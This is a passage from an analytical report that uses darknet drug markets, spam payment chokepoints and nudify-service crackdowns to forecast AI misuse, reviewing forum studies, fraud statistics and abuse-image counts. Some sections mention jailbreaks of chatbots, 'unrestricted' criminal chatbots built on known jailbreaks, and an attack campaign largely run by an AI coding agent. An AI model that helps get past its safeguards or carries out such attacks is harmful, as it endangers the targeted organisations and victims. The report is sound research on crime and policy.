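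Suppose the number of newcomers triples after a capable AI model becomes free to download. If most of them earn less than $5,000 and disappear within a year, easier tools are mainly producing failed criminals. If the typical newcomer earns as much as before, the supply of victims is not yet limiting growth, and the recent fall in ransomware income is a poor guide to the effects of AI. Researchers would also need to know how much damage the failed criminals cause. Insurers' records of all their clients' incidents would be a better source for this than gangs' lists of victims.

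Waiting for another worm would be a slow way to learn whether AI has made major attacks more likely. If AI tripled the yearly chance of one from 13% to 39%, there would still be a 23% chance of three years without one, compared with 66% if AI had made no difference. Researchers can test ability more directly by turning GovAI's scenario into an experiment. They could recruit 80 moderately skilled professionals, give half of them an AI model for three months, and have everyone work on isolated systems and report any flaws to the software's makers. If ten of the 40 with AI succeeded and none of the others did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

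Willingness is harder to test, but how gangs use powerful flaws is some evidence of it. In 2025 a gang called Cl0p used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software to steal data from hundreds of organisations and extort them. If gangs keep choosing this kind of theft even when they have flaws that could spread a worm, GovAI's 4% will look more reasonable than the forecasters' 90%.

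## Can shutdowns and payment controls contain a market? Evidence from darknet drugs

The anonymous sites where criminals sold small amounts of malware made most of their money from illegal drugs. Drugs are physical goods, so they have less in common with AI than pirated songs or spam do. But police have closed one leading drug site after another since 2013, and researchers have measured the trade before and after several of these closures. Their results help show whether removing a service that many offenders use reduces the harm or just moves it elsewhere, a question that also arises with AI misuse.

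### How a darknet market works

Silk Road, which opened in February 2011, worked like eBay. Independent dealers listed and sold the goods, and the site took a commission that averaged about 7.4% in 2012.

*Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) describes the steps in a purchase on Silk Road. The buyer visits the site through Tor, software that hides the buyer's internet address from the site and the site's address from the buyer. He pays in bitcoin, which people can send to each other without a bank. The site holds the money in escrow and pays the dealer only when the buyer confirms that the drugs have arrived by post. The buyer then has to rate the purchase.

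Escrow and ratings let strangers trade even though they can't take each other to court. A dealer who ships nothing doesn't get paid, and one with hundreds of good ratings has a reputation worth protecting. But the system doesn't protect users from the site's operators, who hold everyone's money and can disappear with it, which users call an exit scam.

Christin copied Silk Road's pages almost daily for nearly six months in 2012 and counted each rating as one sale. He estimated sales of about $1.2 million a month. This is probably too low, because a buyer leaves one rating however much he orders. The number of dealers was growing steadily by about 50 a month. Sales then grew much faster than that trend suggested, reaching around $300,000 a day by mid-2013, about seven times the 2012 average.

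Christin doubted that police could do much. Disrupting Tor would harm people who use it to escape repressive governments, and most items on the site were available for international delivery, which suggested that dealers weren't worried about customs. He thought reducing demand for drugs was the most practical response.

### What happened after each closure

American authorities closed Silk Road in October 2013, arrested its operator and seized the money in escrow. Soska and Christin (2015) tracked the aftermath in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, copying the pages of 35 markets a total of 1,908 times. Dealers and buyers moved to rival sites within weeks. By late January 2014 total sales were far higher than before the closure, even though one of those rivals had shut in an apparent exit scam.

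In November 2014 police from 16 European countries and the United States closed several markets at once in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) tracked five markets from about ten months before the operation to five months after it. The number of ratings fell for nine weeks, then rose well above its earlier level. Ratings also fell on Agora and Evolution, which police had not closed, so the operation seems to have frightened people on those markets too.

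The trade recovered, although few dealers from the closed markets visibly moved to Agora or Evolution. Of those who had sold only on closed sites, 6% were selling on either market four weeks later and 8% after 12 weeks. Others may have come back under new names, which the researchers could not detect.

Prices hardly changed. Some economists think of drug enforcement as a tax, because dealers charge more to make up for the risk of prison. On that theory, steady prices suggest that the dealers who carried on did not feel much more at risk.

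The data for this study are patchy, since the person who collected them saved up to four copies of the markets in some weeks and none in others. Comparing sales after a closure with the level before it can also make the closure look less effective than it was, because sales were already growing. If a market grows 10% a month and takes three months to regain its old level after a police operation, it is still 25% smaller than it would have been, because it would otherwise have grown by a third. These studies show that the trade survived, but they can't rule out a lasting effect.

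Dishonest operators may do more damage to darknet markets than police do. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 markets. In its data, the number of dealers fell by 627 after the police Operation Onymous and by 910 after Evolution, then the largest market, closed in an exit scam in March 2015.

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti et al., 2019) used 133 million bitcoin transactions to study 24 unexpected market closures. Most people who moved went to a single existing market, usually the one with the highest sales, and their trading quickly recovered. The study focused on people who moved, so it provides less evidence about those who gave up.

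Some of the trade doesn't need a market. *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (2021) examined 31 million bitcoin transactions among users of 40 markets. Half of the users also paid one another directly, and these payments added up to more than the markets' own sales. Pairs who traded regularly tended to continue after their market closed. Bitcoin records don't show what a payment was for, so some of these payments may have had nothing to do with drugs. Still, a buyer who already knows a dealer loses little when the site that introduced them closes.

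In 2017 police tried to undermine trust between users through Operation Bayonet. The FBI closed AlphaBay while Dutch police secretly ran a rival market, Hansa, expecting AlphaBay's users to flee there. *Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) studied the dealers who later moved to a third site, Dream Market.

More than half of these dealers (54%) kept the same user name and encryption key, according to the technology news site TNW (2017), which reported on the research. Giving these up would have meant losing their reputations. Once the sting became public, many more dealers started again with no history. Bayonet therefore seems to have made more dealers lose their reputations than an ordinary closure does, but these figures cover only dealers' names and cannot show whether people bought fewer drugs.

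The seizure of Archetyp by European police in June 2025 suggests that dealers have become better at keeping their reputations when a market closes. The site had more than half a million users, according to *An archetypal drug market*, published by the organised-crime research group Global Initiative. Archetyp had encouraged dealers to use digitally signed messages to prove their identity on new sites. Within hours of the closure, dealers were back on forums looking for their customers, and many soon moved to a market called Abacus. Abacus closed in early July, apparently in an exit scam.

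### The trade today

*Trends in the availability and types of drugs sold on the internet* (Man, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 English-language markets from October 2024 to September 2025. Five closed during the year. Police seized one, two probably ended in exit scams, one announced its closure, and the last disappeared for unknown reasons. Yet the number of drug listings rose 42%, from 27,630 to 39,288.

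That increase is weak evidence of growth. It was not statistically significant, and Drughub, which had 10,885 of the listings in September 2025, was only added to the monitoring in March. Drughub's forum page dates from 2023, so the earlier counts may have missed goods already on sale.

The number of listings is also a poor measure of sales. In 2014, as new dealers joined Evolution, average sales per listing fell in two months from about $85 a day to $19, according to Soska and Christin.

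About a third of the monitored markets closed within a year, but the trade as a whole has survived every closure since 2011. These facts give very different base rates for predicting the effect of shutting down an AI service, so a forecaster should first decide whether they are predicting what happens to that service or to the misuse as a whole.

Analysts traced nearly $2.6 billion of cryptocurrency to darknet markets in 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026). *Chainalysis Reports Highlights the Evolution of Illicit Activities in the Darknet Market*, a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that the total had fallen to around $2 billion in 2022 and has risen since. Drugs are a small part of cryptocurrency crime. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts all illicit flows in 2025 at $158 billion, about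 60 times the darknet total, though it may count flows differently.

### Predictions that online sales would transform the drug trade

In August 2013 Silk Road's operator told Forbes that the site and its users had won the war on drugs. Police closed the site two months later. Around 2015 Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reported fears that anonymous markets would encourage more dealers to sell directly to users. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni wrote that online sales could disrupt the whole distribution of illegal drugs if dealers and users adopted them widely.

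Darknet drug sales have grown from about $15 million a year on Silk Road in 2012 to $2.6 billion. But drug users worldwide spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If they spend $400 billion, darknet markets account for about 0.65% of the total.

Darknet markets changed only the retail end of the drug trade. Soska and Christin found that most dealers took in less than $10,000 over the whole period they studied, and concluded that the sites mainly competed with street dealers. Farmers still had to grow the crops, and smugglers still had to move large quantities across borders. Most forms of AI misuse have no equivalent physical supply chain, so the small share of the drug trade that moved online is a poor guide to how far AI will spread among fraudsters.

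### Why Russia was different

Most darknet revenue goes to Russian-language markets, which rarely use the post. A courier hides the drugs in the buyer's city, and the site sends the buyer the location after payment. Delivery can take hours instead of days, and the package never passes through a sorting office or customs.

Hydra, which opened in 2015, was the largest of these markets. The US Justice Department estimated that it accounted for 80% of all darknet market cryptocurrency transactions in 2021. German police seized its servers in April 2022, which probably explains most of that year's fall in the worldwide total. Several Russian-language sites then competed to replace it. According to Chainalysis, the largest took in more than $700 million in 2024, while Abacus, the biggest Western market, took in just over $40 million.

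Local conditions probably explain this gap, since Tor and bitcoin work the same way in Russia as in the West. Russia had plenty of people willing to work as couriers, and its police had little reason to help Western investigators. Western buyers may also have had easier alternatives, such as ordering from a local dealer by text message. It is unclear how much each of these contributed.

A forecast based only on the English-language markets, where online drug sales stayed small, would have badly underestimated sales in Russia. AI misuse may also vary between countries. For example, voice-cloning scams could do far more damage where bank transfers are instant and irreversible than where banks hold suspicious payments for a day.

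### The banks behind spam

Darknet markets recovered quickly partly because users could find the same service on another site. Spammers who advertised pills and counterfeit software depended on banks willing to process card payments, which were much harder to replace. Card processing was a chokepoint, a service that many offenders depend on and few firms supply.

When someone pays a website by card, the seller's bank requests the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. The seller's bank has to cover any refunds if the seller disappears, so many banks refuse risky businesses. Banks that accept them often hold back 10% of the money for three to six months.

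In 2011 researchers reported on test purchases from websites advertised in spam. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of the goods. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing these banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from severe setbacks before.

Banks were still a promising target because of how much an offender loses when an account closes:

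cost of a shutdown = cost of a replacement + sales lost while waiting + money forfeited

Suppose a seller takes in $10,000 a day. If someone suspends his web address, he can replace it within an hour for a few dollars, losing about $400 in sales. If he loses his bank, he may spend three weeks finding another and lose $210,000 in sales. He may also forfeit the 10% of sales that the bank held back over the previous 180 days, another $180,000.

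Visa tightened its rules in 2011, which made it possible to test this. Owners of counterfeited brands began making test purchases, identifying the seller's bank and complaining to the card networks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked 40 sales operations over two years through their own test purchases. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the result of their next order after a seller stopped using a payment account.

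| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, after a complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a new bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Failed, as did all later orders | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. They also put software sellers out of action more often, but did not have this effect on pharmacies. The software figures come from only 16 accounts, and brand owners chose whom to report, so the difference could partly reflect their choices.

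Other evidence also suggests that counterfeit software sellers suffered more. The campaign against them reported nearly every operation and then each new account that operation opened. In late 2011 a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all of these operations had closed, although at least two survived.

Pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and the campaign against them was less thorough, but they still lost customers because of it. One operation tried to screen out test buyers by demanding photo identification, and a marketer who worked for it said that only about 10% of his orders then went through. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts sporadically raises sellers' costs, but that driving them out of business takes persistent action against all of them.

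Darknet markets have no such bank to report. Their users still pay mostly in bitcoin, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), and no company can freeze a bitcoin payment between two people. By contrast, companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, often freeze money linked to crime.

Bitcoin users may still need a company to exchange their bitcoin for ordinary money. Christin noted in 2012 that these exchanges know who their customers are, and that police might identify a large dealer when he cashed out.

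### Banning users of an AI model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can close accounts and change the safeguards for everyone at once. It cannot do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Developers use this power. In August 2025 Anthropic reported banning a criminal, but only after the person had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules between February 2024, when it began reporting on them, and October 2025. Like the number of markets police have seized, these counts measure enforcement, not how much misuse remains.

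The effect of a ban depends on how easily offenders can replace what they lost. If they can open another account in minutes, or download a free model that is nearly as good, a ban sets them back about as much as losing a web address set back a spammer. It sets them back much more if only a hosted model can do the job. Hackers who choose Claude or ChatGPT because open models need more expertise and computing power are somewhere in between.

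The advantage may also be temporary. If open-weight models reach the same ability six months later, strict control of hosted models gives defenders about six months to prepare. That time is valuable if software companies use it to fix flaws, but it does little for victims of fake nudes, who can't protect themselves by patching software.

A company also has to want to stop the misuse. In January 2026, users of the social network X made sexualised images of real people on a huge scale with its hosted chatbot, Grok. X had the technical means to prevent these images from the start, but it restricted the feature only after an international outcry. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

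### Action against "nudify" services

A "nudify" service turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Many of these services use open models, so nobody can withdraw the underlying software. But most customers use a website or app, which depends on other companies for hosting, advertising and payment.

Some of those companies are very large. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify websites and found that 62 of them used hosting or related services from Amazon or Cloudflare. It estimated that the sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year.

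App stores are another chokepoint. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 apps that could make such images in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple then removed 28 of them and Google suspended others. Both companies already had rules against this kind of app but had not enforced them on these apps before the report.

Lawsuits have also targeted nudify services and their advertising. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in 2024, and by June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California. That month, Meta sued the company behind the CrushAI app to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

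Pressure from payment companies has also affected the supply of open models. In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share customised image models, banned models designed to depict real people, saying that payment companies required it. People who had already downloaded these models could keep using them, but new users could no longer find them on the site. In August 2025 the attorneys general of 47 American states and territories urged card networks and other payment companies to do more to cut off sellers of fake sexual images.

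Most evidence on these measures consists of removal counts. Researchers could learn more by tracking visits to all known nudify services before and after each action, as Soska and Christin did with sales on drug markets. Visits to a closed site always fall, so only total visits across all services can show how many users went elsewhere.

Nudify services may be easier to disrupt than drug markets. Many of their users are probably acting on impulse, and a teenager who can't find an app may not learn to run an open model on his own computer. Darknet buyers had already installed Tor and obtained bitcoin, so they could easily switch to another market. Nudify customers rely on cards and app stores, but the companies that run them have a chance to contain the misuse only if they act together and keep doing so, as in the campaign against counterfeit software.

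The benefit would also depend on which users gave up. Suppose that 90 of every 100 users are casual and target one person each, while the other ten are determined and target five each, for a total of 140 victims. If closures stop 80% of the casual users and none of the determined ones, the number of users falls by 72%, from 100 to 28, but the number of victims falls by only 51%, from 140 to 68.

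## How AI misuse has developed since 2022

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there are now four years of AI misuse to compare with the older markets. There is no single good measure of it. Academics have read what criminals write on forums, AI companies have described customers they banned, the FBI has counted complaints that mention AI, and a British charity has counted AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

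### What criminals write about AI

The most detailed evidence on ordinary cybercriminals comes from Hughes and colleagues, who proposed the two extreme futures, Vibercrime and the Stand-Alone Complex. To see which was closer to reality, they searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept the 97,895 threads that began after ChatGPT's release, the latest from December 2025.

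That number overstates how much criminals were discussing AI, because words like "model" have other meanings. When the team used an AI model to keep only the threads about coding or hacking with AI, it removed 97.3% of the threads.

Two researchers then read 3,203 threads by hand: 300 random threads, 300 spread across different topics and the 2,603 that the AI model had picked out. The model's selection was misleading on its own because it consisted mostly of long discussions about coding. The other 600 threads showed that people more often used AI for other things.

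People who could already program found chatbots useful for looking up errors and writing routine code, often for their day jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained little because they couldn't tell why a faulty program failed and could get ready-made scripts elsewhere. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw, and no serious malware for sale with AI built in. Almost nobody discussed using AI agents to run servers, manage botnets or launder money.

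AI made more difference to schemes that already depended on automation. People used it to fill ad-funded websites with articles, produce e-books and run social media bots. Romance scammers used it to talk to more victims at once. Many of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week, and some were becoming less profitable. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to legitimate chatbots.

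Safeguards on the main chatbots also seemed to limit misuse. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, rarely worked for more than a week. Some turned to open models on their own computers, but these models were slower and less capable.

A separate study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern on Dread, a large darknet discussion forum. The researchers assigned each of nine communities to a stage of fraud and searched its posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related terms.

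| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card details and other data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

If people in the last two groups had mentioned AI as often as the hackers did, they would have mentioned it about 185 times instead of eight. This fits the argument that AI helps offenders least when they collect the money. However, mentions don't measure use directly, and launderers may have little reason to name their software. Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI as saturating the communities that share knowledge, which is a strong term for a topic that appears in at most about 1% of posts.

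Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were giving criminals a large advantage, someone on the forums would be selling guides or tools based on it. That is a reasonable inference, but they interpret declining discussion in different ways. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which they take as a sign that the method had begun to work well. Discussion of criminal chatbots also declined, but they conclude that those products had disappointed people. The content of the posts may support both readings, but a drop in the number of posts doesn't show whether a method succeeded or failed.

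Data from open forums also leave out government hackers and closed gangs, who could probably do the most with AI. Both archives end before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, so they don't cover how criminals use the models of late 2026. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a major innovation could spread in 2026.

### Attacks that AI largely carried out

The best evidence that AI is changing serious hacking comes from the companies whose models the hackers used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

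Hughes and colleagues note that the group used AI mainly to run ordinary open-source tools on a larger scale, and they cite a rebuttal focused on how often the attacks failed. But failure matters less when each attempt takes little effort. Suppose a team can attack three targets a month without AI and succeeds half the time, for an average of 1.5 break-ins. If AI lets it attack 30 targets a month and only 10% of the attacks work, it averages three.

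AI also helped the extortionist whom Anthropic banned in August 2025 and the hacker behind JadePuffer each do work that used to take a gang. These look like early examples of the Stand-Alone Complex, but a handful of cases can't show how common such attacks are.

Company reports have the opposite weakness to forum studies. An AI company can see what its own users do, but not what people do with other models, and it publishes only some of the cases it catches. Outsiders usually can't check the evidence. A company may also benefit if its reports make its models look powerful, although admitting that foreign spies used its product is bad publicity.

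Security agencies have shortened their timelines. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make hacking more effective by 2027, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then. In June 2026 it and the other Five Eyes agencies warned that advanced AI hacking abilities could be months away. The 2025 judgement may still be correct, since people made the main decisions in the espionage campaign, but a company that relied on it would have had less time to prepare than expected.

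These cases only partly contradict the forum studies. The studies found that AI mainly helped people who already had skills, and a state hacking team is highly skilled. The extortion cases are harder to reconcile with the view that AI would not change the routine work of crime, because in JadePuffer the agents handled part of that work, including the negotiation.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft of 2026 shows how hard it is to measure what AI contributed to a single crime. In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that, according to Binance, the thieves used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the exchange's internal AI tools.

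Press articles emphasised different parts of this account. Constantin put the interview in the headline. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees for "vibe coding", describing a program to an AI and accepting the code it writes with little checking. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

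The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, The Record reported in November 2026. It had also blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Those hackers first took over the computer of a developer at a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They did not hijack an AI tool at Bybit, which roughly suggests that the Binance thieves might have succeeded without one too.

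AI's contribution could therefore be anywhere from zero to $6.3 billion. If the thieves would have had a 60% chance of succeeding without the AI tool, its expected contribution is 40% of the loss, or about $2.5 billion. Nobody outside the investigation has a good basis for choosing that percentage. Whether to count the theft as AI misuse matters a great deal, because $6.3 billion is seven times the AI-related losses the FBI recorded in 2025.

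The case also shows a gap in forecasts based on uplift. Tests such as Cybench measure how well a model can attack, but here AI may have raised the chance of success by making the victim easier to attack. *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's forum study, warned before the theft that the immediate danger came from companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems.

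### Fraud losses in official figures

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, twice the average for the others. Part of this gap exists because AI turns up more in investment fraud, where losses are larger, so it doesn't mean that AI doubled what scammers could steal. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. That was 71% of the AI-related total, compared with 41% of all losses.

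The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI to write a message or clone a voice. Some cases may also be wrongly counted, because a victim of a fake fund that promised to trade with AI might mention AI even if the scammers never used it. The total covers all reported losses linked to AI, including money that scammers would have stolen without it, so it doesn't measure how much AI increased losses.

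A better test is whether total losses grew faster after 2022. The FBI's annual reports give these figures.

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 22% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew more slowly in percentage terms in the three years after ChatGPT's release than in the two years before it, although the last two increases were the largest in dollars. Neither pattern isolates AI's effect, but the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI allows a rough limit. Losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, and those complaints would account for only about a fifth of the increase even if there had been no AI-related fraud in 2024. AI that victims failed to notice could have added more.

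Some of the rise may come from more victims reporting crimes in 2025, rather than from more crime. Complaints rose about 17%, from 859,532 to just over a million, while the average loss per complaint rose only 7%.

The evidence is mixed for the types of fraud that AI should help most. Losses from business email compromise rose from about $2.8 billion to $3 billion, a much slower increase than in losses overall. Losses to people posing as government officials almost doubled, from about $406 million to $797.9 million in 2025, according to IC3. Both crimes rely on impersonation, so easier impersonation alone can't explain the difference.

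Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60% more than in 2024, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Their increase made up roughly two-thirds of the total rise. Scams using cloned voices of relatives may have contributed, but so may fake investments and technical support scams that need no AI, and the published totals don't separate them.

### Counts of AI-made sexual images

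The longest official-looking series on AI sexual images covers only child sexual abuse material. It comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. The table uses yearly counts from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). The totals for 2024 and for still images come from subtracting one published IWF figure from another.

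| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-made images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% |
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| AI-made still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |
| Reports of all child sexual abuse material | 291,730 | 312,030 | +7% |

The growth rate for 2025 could therefore be given as 15%, 154% or more than 26,000%, while still images fell by a third. The IWF says the totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that several open-source video models came out in 2025, and its analysts believe some offenders switched from still images to video.

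The fall in still images didn't last. The IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The 2025 figure is slightly lower than the one in the table, perhaps because the IWF revised its count. A forecaster who took the 2025 decline as a sign of saturation would have been wrong within six months, and the same inference would have been wrong when ransomware payments fell in 2022.

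AI-made material was still a small part of what the IWF found in 2025. About one in 640 confirmed reports contained it, and the increase in these reports accounted for only about 1.5% of the rise in all reports. But the number of reports is a poor measure of severity. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

Children's own reports are a closer measure of the number of victims. In the first half of 2026, the British service Report Remove received 420 reports from children who believed a sexual image of them was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of those images may have involved ordinary editing software. More children may also have heard of the service. Even so, the annual rate of reports roughly doubled, which suggests that offenders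 are not only making more pictures of the same victims.

There is some evidence on whether AI brings in new offenders. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which runs a British helpline for people worried about their own behaviour, said the number of callers who mentioned using AI to view or create sexual images of children doubled in a year. Of those who had seen AI images, 91% had also seen sexual images of real children. This suggests that many users of AI were already offending, but the figure doesn't show which kind of image they saw first, and people who call a helpline may differ from those who don't.

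Researchers have mostly tracked fake nudes of adults by counting visits to nudify sites. Graphika, which studies online manipulation, found that 34 services had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, above Indicator's monthly average for 85 sites in 2025. The two totals cover different lists of sites, so they can't show whether use fell. They also leave out apps and bots on messaging services. As with illegal television subscriptions, people may have moved to services that aren't counted.

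Prices are also a clue to how well safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum seller who offered fake nudes in 2023 for $1 each, or 90 for $75. In January 2026, Grok's users could make such images without paying a forum seller, and no trend in earlier prices or visits would have predicted that a large company would allow this.

### What happened to the criminal chatbots

WormGPT appeared on hacking forums in mid-2023, and FraudGPT followed soon after. Sellers advertised both as chatbots that had no safety rules and would write phishing emails and malware. According to press reports at the time, WormGPT cost about €60 a month and FraudGPT $200, while the paid version of ChatGPT cost $20.

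*Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) traced 212 criminal AI services to only eight underlying models, so many sellers were repackaging the same few products. Some of the services produced basic attack code, phishing emails and fake websites when the researchers tested them. One service took in about $28,000 in two months, about half of what the entire malware category on eight darknet markets had earned in six years, so criminals were clearly curious about AI.

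Few users seem to have been satisfied. Hughes and colleagues found many people asking for free access to these chatbots, but hardly anyone describing a successful crime committed with one. Reviewers complained that the code didn't work unless an expert guided the chatbot. The developers of one well-known service closed it and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", which anyone could copy with a free model and a known jailbreak.

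WormGPT closed in August 2023, within weeks of its first press coverage, but other sellers reused its name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found new versions that ran on Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model. In eight years of posts on Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues found 109 mentions of WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar tools, compared with 375 of ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots.

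The failure of these products is weak evidence that AI is not useful to criminals. A fraudster who can get help from a mainstream chatbot does not need a worse and more expensive one. Demand for criminal chatbots could even rise if the main developers tighten their safeguards, so sales may be a better measure of how well those safeguards work than of how much crime involves AI.

### Which predictions have held up

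Each kind of misuse has partly followed the older market it most resembles.

| AI misuse | Closest past market | Where it has followed the past | Where it has differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Malware | Most ordinary criminals still use old tools | Agents have run much of a few serious attacks |
| Fraud | Spam | AI use in messages grew much faster than known AI-related losses | AI-related complaints involve large sums, often from fake investments |
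| Sexual images | Piracy | Ordinary users adopted the tools before institutions reacted | Reports of new victims are still rising, and no legal product can replace the images |
| Criminal chatbots | Hacking tools on darknet markets | Small sales, short lives and quick replacements | Buyers could often use a mainstream product instead |

Predictions that AI misuse would follow the historical record were most accurate for criminal chatbots and for ordinary cybercrime up to the end of 2025. AI spread first through schemes that were already automated, beginners gained little, and some schemes soon became saturated. The six-stage model was less accurate for AI-generated sexual images, as its critics could have expected.

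The view that AI breaks the pattern has been more accurate about speed. The IWF's count of AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year, and security agencies went from doubting that advanced attacks would be automated before 2027 to warning that this ability was months away. Its prediction about newcomers has been less accurate. The forums show no wave of unskilled people becoming capable hackers, and fraud losses have not grown faster than they did before 2022. Both forum archives end by January 2026, so that conclusion applies to weaker models than criminals can use now.

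Forecasts that combine a baseline with an estimate of uplift have had more modest success. The simulated experts' estimates in the SaferAI model implied that the AI of 2025 would raise ransomware gangs' numbers and activity only slightly, which fits what researchers saw on the forums. But these estimates can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe 2025 without AI, and the model's range of possible losses was wide enough to fit almost any outcome. The FBI's baseline was more useful because it limited how much of the rise in reported losses could come from fraud that victims recognised as AI-related.

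The same approach, multiplying past harm by a steady percentage, would have missed the two events that stand out in 2026. Grok's images resulted from one company's decision about what its chatbot would allow, and the Binance thieves exploited an AI tool inside the victim's company. The Binance theft alone equaled about 30% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

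## Choosing and weighting past cases for an AI forecast

Forecasts based on past trends can miss major events, so a forecast of AI misuse needs both a base rate and an explicit allowance for surprise. A forecaster can define the question, list past markets, weight them by how closely their causes match those of AI misuse, and only then estimate the chance that AI has changed the process.

### Settling the question first

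A usable forecasting question specifies the quantity, the period, the data source and the date for checking the answer. Nobody can score "Will AI make ransomware worse?", because attacks, ransoms and total damage have moved in different directions.

The choice of source can change the estimate. Chainalysis and FinCEN both publish yearly totals of ransom payments, and both show a record in 2023. Chainalysis, which traces payments worldwide, put that year's total at $1.25 billion in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. FinCEN put it at about $1.1 billion, using reports that American financial institutions file. Those reports include attempted as well as completed payments.

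Old totals also change. Chainalysis at first traced $602 million of ransomware payments for 2021, as Schneier notes in *Ransomware Payments Are Down*. By May 2022 it had traced $712 million, Koven (2022) told a US Senate committee, and its later totals were $766 million and $983 million, the last 63% above the first. In May 2022 its figure for 2020 was $694 million, so 2021 looked like a record by less than 3%, much less than the revisions that followed. Anyone writing a forecast question about a record therefore has to specify which edition of the figures will settle it.

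### Listing cases before looking up their outcomes

Next, the forecaster lists every class the new case could belong to, without checking how the past cases in each class turned out. Someone who already knows the outcomes will easily find reasons to prefer the classes that support their hunch.

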